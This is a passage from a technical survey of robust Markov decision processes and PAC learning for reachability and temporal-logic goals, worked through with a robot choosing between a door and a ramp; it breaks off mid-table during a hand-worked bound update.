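| Crowds (anonymity protocol) | 77 | 127 s | 8.5 s | 16.7% |
| Oscillators | 57 | 5.1 s | 0.002 s | 94.6% |

In the models where the distance is continuous for every pair, the test took at most about a hundredth of a second. Computing the distance itself is the main obstacle, and it limited the experiments to models with fewer than 200 states. The test also does not determine how far the distance can jump.

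The result allows errors that add new transitions, and Fatmi and colleagues leave the case of a known support for future work. The distance can still jump when the support is known. For example, two copies of a fair coin that is tossed forever, with the sides as labels, are bisimilar, so their distance is 0. If one coin instead lands heads with probability 0.500001, the two sequences of tosses eventually differ with probability 1, however they are drawn jointly, so the distance jumps to 1 even though no transition has been added or removed. With a fixed support, the probability of achieving any single reachability goal still varies continuously, so a planner who knows the support and cares about only one such goal may be able to merge states that fail the test.

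## Planning against a set of possible models

A planner who cannot measure the fragile probabilities accurately can instead look for a policy that does well whatever they turn out to be. A robust MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but a set of possible transition functions instead of a single one. A policy's guarantee is its lowest value over all models in the set, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest guarantee:

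guaranteed value = max over policies π of [min over P in the set of V_P(π)],

where V_P(π) is the probability that π reaches the target when the transition probabilities are P. If the true MDP is in the set, the policy does at least this well in it.

The problem's difficulty depends on the shape of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main cases. A set is rectangular if the probabilities for each action in each state can vary independently of all others. For discounted rewards and convex rectangular sets, computing a policy's guarantee takes polynomial time, but if probabilities in different states depend on each other, the problem is NP-hard. With a rectangular set, it also makes no difference whether the worst probabilities stay fixed or can change each time an action is taken.

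The most common rectangular model is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses interval MDPs as finite approximations of systems with continuous states, and notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm can solve them. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that, for such bounds and any fixed discount factor, policy iteration takes a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the size of the model, however many digits the probabilities have.

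### Robust value iteration

For a rectangular set, the value equation needs only one change. If s is not a target state,

V(s) = max over actions a of [min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)],

where P(s, a) now stands for the set of possible next-state distributions. Robust value iteration solves this equation by repeated substitution, just as ordinary value iteration does. With intervals, the inner minimum requires only sorting:

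1. Sort the next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound, and compute how much probability is left over.
3. Go through the list in order, raising each probability to its upper bound until nothing is left over.

Suppose the planner knows that u lies in [0.0005, 0.0015] and v in [0, 0.0002]. The probability of staying at the start then lies in [0.9983, 0.9995]. Let x be the current value of the start under "always door".

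| Next state | Value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trap | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| start | x | 0.9983 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 |
| target | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.9988, which leaves 0.0012. The trap gets 0.0002 of this, the start gets 0.001, and the target gets nothing extra. The iteration therefore converges to the solution of x = 0.0005 + 0.9993·x, which is 0.0005/0.0007 ≈ 0.714.

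If the ramp is known to succeed with probability 0.9, the robust planner takes it. A planner who uses the midpoints of the intervals, u = 0.001 and v = 0.0001, calculates that the door succeeds with probability 0.909 and chooses the door. In the near tie, where the true v was 0.0002, that choice reduced the probability of success by 0.067, a loss the robust planner avoids.

### When the set includes a door that never opens

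If we reduce the lower bound on u to b and change nothing else, the door's guarantee is b/(b + 0.0002).

| Lower bound on u | Guarantee of "always door" |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.714 |
| 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 0 |

Moving one end of one interval by 0.0005 lowers the guarantee from 0.714 to 0, because the set then includes a model in which the door never opens. If the planner knows that v = 0, the change is even more abrupt, since the guarantee is 1 for every positive b and 0 for b = 0. The jump at u = v = 0 therefore also appears in the guarantee.

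Intervals estimated from data often include 0. If one push in a thousand succeeds, a 99% interval from Hoeffding's inequality includes u = 0 until the robot has pushed about 2.6 million times, even though a single success proves that u is positive. A planner who uses this interval and knows that v = 0 can therefore lose a guarantee of reaching the goal with probability 1.

### Requiring the same support in every model

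Many methods avoid the problem by requiring all models in the set to have the same support, meaning that for each state and action, all distributions in the set have the same possible next states. The traps and end components are then the same in every model, so the planner can find them once from the graph. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this the constant-support assumption. Suilen, Badings and colleagues build it into their definition of an interval MDP, where a lower bound can be 0 only if the upper bound is also 0.

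Their continuity lemma states that if the sets are also closed, the value of any fixed policy varies continuously with the transition probabilities. Closedness matters because it keeps each possible transition's probability above some positive number. For reachability, the proof uses the exact formula from the sensitivity analysis of a single model, which weights each error by an expected number of visits. This number is finite for every state that a run eventually leaves for good, so the difference between two models' values goes to zero as the errors do. Chatterjee's bound, which also requires a common support, gives a rate for this convergence.

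A continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum, so the set contains a worst model. Meggendorfer and colleagues deduce that an optimal robust policy exists and that it can be memoryless and deterministic. They also give an example without the assumption, which amounts to a door with v = u². Its value is 1/(1 + u) for positive u and 0 for u = 0, so the value can get arbitrarily close to 1, but no model attains 1. A planner who wants to avoid the target then has no worst model, because the worst case for that planner is the highest value.

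Constant support is sufficient but not always necessary. The interval [0, 0.0002] for v violates it, since only some models in the set allow a fall into the trap. This violation is harmless, because raising the lower bound on v to 0.000001 leaves the guarantee at 0.714. But if v = 0 and u may be 0, raising the lower bound on u to 0.000001 increases the guarantee from 0 to 1.

In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe this replacement as a way to preserve a graph that the planner already knows. They add that robust value iteration can handle intervals containing 0 directly when the goal is reachability, but that the change of graph complicates planning for general temporal logic. A planner who does not know whether the door can open should therefore keep 0 in the interval.

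### Computing the guarantee to a known accuracy

Like ordinary value iteration, robust value iteration needs a sound stopping rule. A common rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small threshold, but this is unsound. With a threshold of 0.001, it stops after one round for "always door" and returns 0.0005 instead of 0.714, because the first round adds only 0.0005.

Meggendorfer and colleagues extend the sound method for ordinary MDPs, which merges end components and iterates from both below and above, to robust MDPs. For the door, with a tiny positive lower bound on v, each round multiplies the gap between the two iterations by 0.9993, so reaching an accuracy of one millionth takes about 20,000 rounds. The method also works for sets other than intervals. The inner minimum takes polynomial time to compute for any set defined by linear constraints and, under several distance measures,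 for the set of all distributions within a given distance of an estimate.

With the inner minimum, there is no need to construct the game between the planner and an imaginary opponent who picks the worst model. Constructing that game can require exponential space, and skipping it also saves time. On a robot navigation problem on a slippery 15 × 15 grid, with long-run average reward as the goal, an earlier policy iteration method that constructs the game took 136 seconds, while the new method took less than a second. On a 100 × 100 grid, the earlier method had not finished after 15 minutes, while the new one took 6 seconds.

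PRISM is closer in speed, but its stopping rule does not guarantee accuracy. On four models with between about 21,000 and 217,000 states, PRISM took 25 to 111 seconds, and the new tool took 52 to 88 seconds to compute both bounds to within one millionth. The largest model reported, with 1.46 million states, took 32 seconds.

If the support can vary, merging end components can give wrong values. Suppose an agent can leave one room with value 0.5 and another with value 0.8, and an action "stay" leads to either room, depending on the model. In the worst model, "stay" never takes the agent out of the first room, so that room is worth only 0.5, but merging the rooms would give both the value 0.8.

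When the set of models is given by linear constraints, Meggendorfer and colleagues handle such cases by correcting the upper bounds after each round. For example, if the robot has the ramp and a door with v = 0 and u in [0, 0.0015], the upper bound for the start would otherwise stay at 1, as in an ordinary MDP with u = v = 0. The algorithm uses the current lower bounds to guess the worst model, which has u = 0. In that model the robot can push at the door forever, so the algorithm lowers the upper bound to 0.9, the value of taking the ramp, the best way out. This works for maximising the probability of reaching a target, but they leave open whether an equally efficient method exists for some other goals.

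### Reaching the target with certainty in every model

Deciding whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1 in every model is easier than computing the guarantee, and does not require constant support. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, give an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Find the states from which some policy has a positive probability of reaching the target in every model. Let B be the set of all other states.
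2. Find the states from which, whatever the policy, some model gives a positive probability of entering B. Let Z contain these states and B itself.
3. Delete Z, along with every action that could lead into it in some model.

The algorithm stops when B is empty, and the answer is yes for the states that remain. From each of them, a single memoryless policy has at least a fixed probability m > 0 of reaching the target in every model. A run that has not yet reached the target always has another chance of at least m, so it eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

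Suppose again that v = 0 and u lies in [0, 0.0015]. In the first round, the ramp gives the start a positive probability of reaching the target, so B contains only the trap. The algorithm deletes the trap and the ramp but keeps the start, because the door never leads to the trap. In the second round, only the door is left, and it may never open, so the algorithm deletes the start. If the lower bound on u were 0.0005, the start would remain and the answer would be yes.

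The algorithm needs only yes-or-no answers about the set, such as whether every possible distribution for an action gives a positive probability to certain states. The number of these questions grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Asadi and colleagues also prove that if the guaranteed value is 1, some memoryless deterministic policy attains it, rather than policies only coming arbitrarily close.

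They tested the algorithm on slippery grids of up to 80 × 80 cells and on standard verification models with up to 10,000 states, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. It solved 426 of 432 problems. The baseline, which uses the same policy iteration method but builds the whole game, solved 81. The baseline cannot handle the kind of set used in a third of the problems, but the new algorithm still solved 283 of the other 288. On the 81 problems that both solved, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the baseline took more than 6.

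A second algorithm covers parity goals, and therefore all of linear temporal logic. These goals assign a priority to each state, and a run succeeds if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is even. If the highest priority is k, the number of questions grows at most like |S|^(k+2). A refined version reduces the exponent to the order of log k. In the experiments, however, the simpler version solved all 135 problems, while the refined one solved 120.

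For many practical goals the answer is no. If v can be positive, neither the door nor the ramp is certain to succeed in every model. The algorithm also does not distinguish a guaranteed success probability of 0.999 from one of 0.

### Learning the intervals from data

Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, combine robust planning with data collection. They assume that the planner knows which transitions are possible, and start with the probability interval [0.0001, 0.9999] for each uncertain one. The learner explores with a policy that would be optimal in the most favourable model, so it keeps trying actions that might turn out well. It then updates the intervals, computes a robust policy and repeats the process. The user can stop at any time and take the latest robust policy and its guarantee.

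They compare two ways to update the intervals. One uses Hoeffding's inequality to build intervals that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The other moves each end of the interval towards the observed frequency, treating the old interval as if it came from a certain number of earlier tries. When the observed frequency lies outside the old interval, this second method gives the old interval less weight, and the new one can be wider. It gives no stated confidence, but its intervals can recover from early mistakes.

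In six test problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and a betting game, the second method was always the first to find an optimal policy. A planner using single estimates instead of intervals tended to overestimate its policies' performance, and needed almost 10,000 runs to find the best policy in an unfavourable version of the betting game. The intervals usually gave conservative estimates. When the transition probabilities changed partway through learning, only the second method found the new optimal policy, and limiting the weight of old data made it faster.

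The lower limit of 0.0001 can invalidate the guarantee, even for the Hoeffding intervals. Suppose the true door has u = 0.00005 and v = 0.0002, so its value is 0.2. If the learned intervals have a lower bound of 0.0001 for u and an upper bound of 0.0002 for v, the guarantee is 0.333, which is higher than the true value. The limit is safe only if it is no larger than p_min.

Later work gets tighter intervals from the same data. Schnitzer and colleagues mention Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact distribution of the counts and are much narrower for rare transitions. When u = 0.001, narrowing it down to roughly [0.0005, 0.0015] with 99% confidence takes about 10.6 million pushes with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 27,000 with the exact distribution, as estimated by the normal approximation.

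Their own contribution concerns probabilities that depend on shared unknowns. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable channels, and the chance of successful communication at each position is a known weighted average of the channels' reliabilities. Suppose the data show that the first channel's reliability lies in [0.85, 0.95], and that the equal average of the two lies in [0.7, 0.8]. The second channel's reliability must then lie in [0.45, 0.75]. The planner can use this interval for a position that relies only on the second channel, even if the rover has never been there. Ordinary interval learning would have to use [0, 1] for an unvisited position.

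The resulting set is not rectangular, so finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace it with slightly larger sets for which the problem is easier to solve. Enlarging the set can only lower the guarantee, so the guarantee remains valid. In their experiments, these sets were still substantially tighter than those from ordinary interval learning.

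### How much caution costs

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so a plan that treats it as an opponent may give up a lot of performance to protect against unlikely conditions.

The robot's choice shows that the objection is sometimes right. With the original intervals, the door's value lies between 0.714 and 1. If the ramp succeeds with probability 0.9, the robust planner's caution is reasonable, because it takes the ramp and loses at most 0.1, while choosing the door could lose up to 0.186. If the ramp succeeds with probability only 0.75, the robust planner still takes it, because 0.75 is more than 0.714. This could lose up to 0.25, while the door could lose at most 0.036. A planner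 that minimised the largest possible loss would choose the door in this second case.

The planner can bound the loss from using the robust policy by also computing the best value in the most favourable model. The true best value cannot exceed this number, and the robust policy cannot do worse than its guarantee, so the loss is at most the difference between the two. If the difference is large, collecting more data before acting may be worthwhile.

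Some of the caution comes from the shape of the set rather than from planning for the worst case. Suppose a harder push makes both success and a fall more likely, so that v is always a tenth of u. The door's value is then 0.909 whatever u is. Separate intervals of [0.0005, 0.0015] for u and [0.00005, 0.00015] for v would reduce the guarantee to 0.769, because they allow a low u with a high v. Since this dependence involves only one action, the planner can impose the constraint v = u/10 and keep the set rectangular, and robust value iteration then gives 0.909. Dependences between different states are harder to exploit, as with the rover.

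Several policies can share the best worst-case guarantee, and Abate and colleagues propose choosing one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. In their example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and a second action leads there with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Every policy has a guarantee of 0, because ξ may be 0, but always taking the second action is better whenever ξ is positive. They prove that, for discounted rewards, an undominated policy with the best guarantee always exists, and that finding it takes little more computation than ordinary robust value iteration.

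The method only breaks ties, so it would not make the robot choose the door over a ramp with a slightly better guarantee. For reachability goals there may also be no policy to select. Suppose v = 0, u lies in [0, 0.0015] and the ramp succeeds with probability 0.9. Pushing 10,000 times before taking the ramp has the same guarantee as taking it at once, 0.9, because a failed push does no harm. If u = 0.0001, the extra pushes raise the probability of success to 0.963. Adding more pushes always raises it further, but a robot that never gives up on the door has a guarantee of 0. The same problem arises with memoryless policies that take the ramp with a small probability at each step. Lowering this probability improves the policy as long as it stays above 0, but at 0 the guarantee also drops to 0.

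## Why no fixed number of samples is enough to learn a reachability goal

More data narrows the set of models that a robust planner has to guard against. For a discounted goal, the planner can calculate in advance how many samples are enough to find a nearly optimal policy, but no such number exists for a reachability goal without some prior knowledge of the transition probabilities.

### The PAC guarantee

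PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner knows the states, the actions and the goal, but not the transition probabilities. It collects samples, each of which consists of trying an action in some state and observing the next state, and then outputs a policy. The learner has a PAC guarantee if there is a function h such that, for every MDP, every epsilon above zero and every β between 0 and 1,

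N = h(|S|, |A|, 1/epsilon, 1/β)

samples are enough for its policy to be epsilon-optimal with probability at least 1 − β. Here β is the accepted risk of failure, so β = 0.05 means 95% confidence.

h does not depend on the transition probabilities. N may grow with the number of states, the number of actions, and the required accuracy and confidence, but once these are fixed, the same N has to work for a door that opens on one push in ten and for a door that opens on one push in a billion. A learner needs such an N if it has to decide how long to sample without knowing how often the door opens.

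Some definitions also require h to be a polynomial, but the impossibility proofs rule out every h, however fast it grows.

### Two doors that look the same

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) base their proof in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* on a pair of mirror-image MDPs. In the robot example, suppose a second door replaces the ramp. Pushing either door moves the robot with probability p and otherwise leaves it at the start.

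| | Left door leads to | Right door leads to |
|---|---|---|
| First MDP | target | trap |
| Second MDP | trap | target |

In both MDPs, a robot that keeps pushing at the correct door reaches the target with probability 1.

No policy does well in both MDPs, even if it alternates between the doors, chooses at random or counts its pushes. The robot eventually moves under any policy, because every push has the same probability p of moving it. Until then its history consists only of failed pushes, so the policy behaves the same way in both MDPs. Let x be the probability that the push that moves the robot is at the left door. The policy's value is x in the first MDP and 1 − x in the second. These values add up to 1, so the policy cannot be epsilon-optimal in both if epsilon is below 1/2.

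The learner's samples help only if the robot moves in at least one of them. However the learner chooses between the doors, the probability of this is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the robot never moves, the samples are equally likely in both MDPs, and so is each policy that the learner might output. Since each of these policies is epsilon-optimal in at most one MDP, there is an MDP in which the learner then fails with probability at least 1/2. Its overall probability of failure in that MDP is at least (1 − p)^N / 2. For β below 1/2, keeping this at or below β requires

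N ≥ log(2β) / log(1 − p),

which is about ln(1/(2β))/p when p is small. As p tends to 0, this number grows without limit, although the numbers of states and actions, epsilon and β all stay the same. Whatever N the function h gives, some p makes it too small.

| p | Chance of seeing a move in 10,000 samples | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | 23,025 |
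| 0.000001 | 1% | 2.3 million |
| 0.00000001 | 0.01% | 230 million |

With 10,000 samples and p = 0.000001, the learner fails in one of the two MDPs with probability above 49%. A learner designed for only these two MDPs can match the bound exactly by tossing a coin if the robot never moves.

The problem gets worse with more doors. If only one of k doors leads to the target, there are k possible MDPs, and a policy's values in them add up to 1. A learner that has not seen the robot move therefore cannot guarantee a value above 1/k.

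The impossibility also follows from the original choice between the ramp and a single door. Suppose the door has either u = p and v = 0, or u = 0 and v = p. Let R be the probability that a policy takes the ramp before the door moves the robot. The policy's value is 1 − 0.1R in the first case and 0.9R in the second, while the best values are 1 and 0.9. A policy within epsilon of the best value in both cases would need R to be at most 10·epsilon and at least 1 − epsilon/0.9, which is impossible for epsilon below 0.09.

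Discounted goals again avoid the problem: with gamma = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, every policy is within 0.0001 of the best.

### Which goals a learner can guarantee

The full theorem of Yang and colleagues is that a learner with a PAC guarantee exists for any formula in linear temporal logic if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. "Reach the target within 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "eventually target", "always not trap" and "always eventually charger" are not.

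For finitary formulas, an existing algorithm is enough. In the product of the MDP and an automaton for the formula, the learner receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, which happens within H steps or not at all. Yang and colleagues then apply a learning algorithm by Dann and colleagues for problems with a deadline. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

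(n·|A|·H³/epsilon² + n²·|A|·H⁴/epsilon) · log(1/β),

where n is the number of states in the product. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but neither its size nor H depends on the transition probabilities. With a deadline of a million steps, H³ alone is 10^18, so the guarantee can exist and still be useless in practice.

For every other formula, the proof turns the two-door problem into a problem about that formula. It uses a pattern of steps that determines whether a run satisfies the formula if the run repeats it for ever. After any finite number of repetitions, the run can still continue in a way that gives the opposite result. For "eventually target", the pattern is a failed push. A run of only failed pushes violates the goal, but after any number of failures the next push could succeed. For "always eventually charger", the pattern is a visit to the charger.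 Endless visits satisfy the goal, but after any finite number of them the robot could leave for good.

Every formula that is not finitary has such a pattern. A deterministic automaton has finitely many states, so every run completes a cycle within a fixed number of steps. Repeating that cycle forever either satisfies the formula or violates it. If no path led from a satisfying cycle to a violating one or the reverse, the first cycle would determine whether the run satisfies the formula, and the formula would be finitary.

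Yang and colleagues label the states of the two-door problem so that the robot goes through this pattern while it is still trying the doors. One door then leads to a continuation that satisfies the formula, and the other to one that violates it. The pattern may take several steps, which requires extra states, but their number depends only on the formula. Satisfying the formula then means going through the correct door, so the lower bound on N still applies. Yang and colleagues later extended the positive half of the theorem to all uniformly continuous objectives, including ones that do not come from temporal logic.

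### Safety goals and long-run average reward

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no learner has a PAC guarantee for safety goals. Their proof uses two MDPs, which correspond to a robot that can stay in one room or move to a second, from which it cannot return. In one MDP, the first room is safe and the floor of the second gives way with probability η at each step. In the other, the first room has the weak floor and the second is safe. The goal is never to fall, and the robot can achieve it with certainty in either MDP if it chooses the safe room at once.

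Suppose that a policy is epsilon-optimal when the first room is safe. A robot that moves to the second room eventually falls, so the policy must keep the robot in the first room for ever with probability at least 1 − epsilon. Until the robot falls, nothing it observes there distinguishes the two MDPs. When the first room has the weak floor, the robot therefore falls at step t with probability at least

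η · (1 − η)^(t−1) · (1 − epsilon).

Over all t, these probabilities add up to 1 − epsilon, so the policy's value in the second MDP is at most epsilon, while the best value is 1. For epsilon below 1/2, no policy is therefore epsilon-optimal in both MDPs.

The rest of the proof uses a slightly different definition of a PAC guarantee. The learner outputs a new policy after every sample and never stops, and N limits how many of these policies may fail to be epsilon-optimal. Alur and colleagues assume that such a learner exists with β = 0.1 and derive a contradiction:

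1. Let K = 2N + 1, and choose η so small that the learner sees no fall in K samples with probability at least 0.9.
2. Run the learner in a third MDP, where both rooms are safe. Each of its first K policies fails to be epsilon-optimal in at least one of the two MDPs with a weak floor. Since K is more than 2N, it cannot happen that at most N policies fail in each. The probability that at most N fail in the first MDP and the probability that at most N fail in the second therefore add up to at most 1.
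3. Now run the learner in one of the MDPs with a weak floor. By the PAC guarantee, at most N of its first K policies fail there with probability at least 0.9. The learner also sees no fall with probability at least 0.9, so both happen with probability at least 0.8.
4. Any sequence of samples without a fall is at least as likely in the third MDP. Each of the two probabilities in step 2 must therefore be at least 0.8, but then they add up to at least 1.6.

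For N = 1,000,000, a fall probability of η = 0.00000005 is already small enough.

The impossibility also holds for long-run average reward. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls and 0 from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the robot never falls and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability of safety. A learner with a PAC guarantee for average reward would therefore also have one for safety. Alur and colleagues add that a modified version of their proof works for reachability.

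Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem is stronger. The proof for safety shows that some safety goal has no PAC guarantee, whereas their theorem applies to each formula that is not finitary. It also covers learners that can sample any state directly, while Alur and colleagues consider only learners that act in the MDP and can reset it to the initial state.

### Checking a policy instead of finding one

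Rare transitions cause the same difficulty when the policy is given. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study whether samples can confirm that a policy reaches the target with probability 1. They use a certificate that assigns a non-negative number to each state. Outside the target, the expected number at the next state must be lower than the current state's number by at least a fixed positive amount.

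Suppose a robot has only a door with v = 0, so it never enters the trap and we can leave the trap out. Assign the number 1 to the start and 0 to the target. These numbers form a certificate if u > 0, because each push reaches the target with probability u and so lowers the expected number by u, but they don't if u = 0. A checker cannot use failed pushes alone to distinguish a door that never opens from one that opens very rarely, so the number of samples it needs grows without limit as u approaches 0.

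Akshay and colleagues conclude that no number of samples based only on the number of states, the number of actions and the confidence is enough to check or produce a certificate. In the door example, only checking is difficult, because the same two numbers work for every positive u.

### Experiments with existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested how the number of samples depends on p for 15 existing algorithms. Each algorithm paired one of five ways of turning a temporal-logic formula into rewards with one of three standard learning methods: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA. In both test environments, the goal was to eventually reach a target.

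| Environment | Meaning of p | Range of p | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door problem | chance that an action moves the agent | 0.1 to 0.001 | 10 to 100,000 |
| Grid with trap cells | chance that the agent stays where it is | 0.9 to 0.6 | 3,540 to 90,000, extended to 150,000 where necessary |

For each algorithm and environment, they tried five values of p and 21 sample sizes. They counted a run as a success if the learned policy was within 0.1 of optimal, and repeated the runs for each setting until the standard deviation of the estimated success rate was at most 0.01.

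In the two-door problem, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. The smaller p was, the more samples an algorithm needed to succeed 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential, but the lower bound they prove grows only in proportion to 1/p. To succeed 90% of the time in both mirror-image MDPs, an algorithm needs at least 16 samples at p = 0.1 and at least 1,609 at p = 0.001. The two descriptions are compatible if "exponential" refers to growth from one tested value of p to the next. Each value was about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so growth in proportion to 1/p would multiply the number of samples by about 3.2 each time.

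They report similar results for the grid, but it is a weaker test of the theorem because the agent moves with probability 1 − p, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, so no move was rare. The range of p in the two-door problem is also modest, whereas the proof needs p to be arbitrarily small. The experiments show the effect is already noticeable at ordinary probabilities, at least for these algorithms.

### What the theorems do not rule out

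Both theorems are about the worst case over all MDPs, so they don't imply that any single MDP is unlearnable. In the two-door problem with p = 0.001, about 2,300 samples give 95% confidence, and for every other positive p some finite number is enough, but the learner cannot calculate this number without knowing p. Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability 1, eventually outputs only optimal policies in any finite MDP, although nobody can say in advance when this will happen.

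A PAC guarantee also fixes the number of samples before the learner sees any data. In the two-door problem, a learner could instead keep trying the doors until the robot first moves. This identifies the correct door with certainty and takes 1/p samples on average. But if both doors might be broken, the learner could wait forever.

The proofs also assume that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. If it knows that p is at least 0.001, the two-door problem no longer rules out a fixed number of samples. Alur and colleagues observe that algorithms for temporal-logic goals often work well in practice and suggest that realistic MDPs may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

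Knowing the support would be enough to tell the two mirror-image MDPs apart, but it is not enough in general. Suppose that when the correct door moves the robot, it leads to the target with probability 99% and to the trap with probability 1%, and that these probabilities are reversed for the wrong door. Both MDPs then have the same support. The values of any policy in the two MDPs still add up to 1, and the best value in each is 0.99, so no policy is epsilon-optimal in both for epsilon below 0.49. Each push still moves the robot with probability p, so the lower bound on N does not change.

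*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) shows that a bound on how long runs take to settle is enough to learn a reachability goal. Let B be an upper bound, over all memoryless deterministic policies and starting states, on the expected time until a run enters a set of states that it will keep revisiting forever. Given B and the ability to sample any state, a learner needs about B/epsilon² samples of each action in each state, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better in general. In the two-door problem, B is at least 1/p, so the number of samples also grows without limit as p shrinks.

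For goals that require infinitely many visits, knowing B is not enough. Suppose a robot in a hall goes to the charger with probability one in a billion at each step and then returns to the hall. The expected settling time is at most one step with or without this rare transition, but the robot visits the charger infinitely often only if the transition exists. Wagner and colleagues prove that such goals require about 1/p + B/epsilon² samples of each action in each state, where p is a lower bound on certain positive transition probabilities.

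## Learning with a known lower bound on transition probabilities

A learner with some prior knowledge of the transition probabilities can again guarantee a nearly optimal policy. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) requires the learned model to have the same support as the true MDP. The learner treats a state as known once it has visited it often enough, and merges all other states into a single sink. It then plans for a deadline of T steps. The resulting policy either has a high probability of meeting the goal by then or leads to a state that is not yet known. The automaton for a temporal-logic goal needs no learning, so a more complicated goal does not increase the number of times the learner has to revise its policy.

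Knowing the support is not enough, because two doors can have the same support and opposite effects. The learner also needs the deadline T, which must be long enough for some policy to do almost as well within T steps as without a deadline. The number of samples grows with T. For a door with u = 0.001 and v = 0, the robot needs about 3,000 steps to get through with probability 0.95, but a learner cannot calculate this number without knowing u. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, object that finding a suitable T is at least as hard as computing the value.

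If a lower bound on p_min is known, the learner needs neither the support nor T. A model estimated from counts has the right support if its error is below p_min, so Chatterjee's theorem limits the planner's loss. For any MDP with three states and p_min of at least 0.01, about 3 billion tries of each action are enough for epsilon = 0.1, with a risk of 0.0001 for each estimated probability. The learner can calculate this number before collecting any data.

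That calculation assumes that the learner can sample every state directly. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that samples only by simulating runs from the initial state. It needs a lower bound on p_min and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. It updates an action's value bounds only after trying the action m times, using the average of the bounds at the m states reached. For the robot, with p_min = 0.01, epsilon = 0.1 and 90% confidence, the paper's formula gives an m of about 10^20. At a billion tries per second, the first update would take about 4,000 years. The extended version (2024) corrects errors in the original and reports problems in the earlier learning method on which it builds.

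In 2016, Daca and co-authors used p_min more efficiently for Markov chains. Their test checks whether a run has stayed in a set of states for so long that it would almost certainly have left if there were an exit with probability p_min or more. Ashok and colleagues extended this test to end components, where the agent chooses the actions, and combined it with estimates of the individual transition probabilities.

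### The algorithm

The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value of every state it has encountered.

1. Simulate a batch of runs and count how often each action leads to each next state. Choose actions at random in the first batch, and later choose those with the highest upper bounds. End a run when it reaches the target or is almost certainly stuck.
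2. For a transition that occurred K times in N tries, compute the lower estimate P̂ = K/N − c, or 0 if this is negative. Here c = √(ln(1/ρ)/(2N)), and ρ is the accepted risk that the estimate is too high.
3. Set both bounds to 1 at the target. Everywhere else, set L to 0 and U to 1.
4. Update the bounds repeatedly, as described below.
5. Look for end components, test them for missed exits, and lower the upper bounds of those that pass.
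6. Stop if U and L differ by less than epsilon at the initial state. Otherwise, halve the total accepted risk for the next round and return to step 1. The risks of all rounds then add up to no more than the chosen limit.

The update in step 4 is

L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · L(s′),

U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · U(s′) + [1 − Σ P̂(s, a, s′)],

and each state takes the highest L and the highest U among its actions. The lower estimates add up to less than 1, and the missing probability could lead anywhere, even to a state that the learner has never seen. The lower bound therefore gives it the value 0 and the upper bound gives it the value 1.

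### Three updates by hand

Suppose the ramp succeeds with probability 0.9 and in the true model the door never moves, so pushing it always leaves the learner at the start. The learner takes the ramp, pushes the door and waits in the trap 1,000 times each. The ramp leads to the target 900 times and to the trap 100 times, and the other two actions never change the state.

The learner also knows that p_min is at least 0.01. Each action therefore has at most 100 possible next states, and the three actions have at most 300 transitions in total. For each transition, the lower estimate could be too high or the learner could miss the transition altogether, so there are at most 600 possible errors. If the learner accepts a risk of 0.0001 for each error, the total risk is at most 6%, and c is 0.068.

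The lower estimates for the ramp are 0.832 for the target and 0.032 for the trap, which leaves a probability of 0.136 unassigned. For the door, the lower estimate for staying at the start is 0.932, which leaves 0.068 unassigned.

| | U(trap) | Bounds for the ramp | Bounds for the door | Bounds for the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1 | | | 0 to 1 |
| First update | 1 | 0.832 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.832 to 1 |
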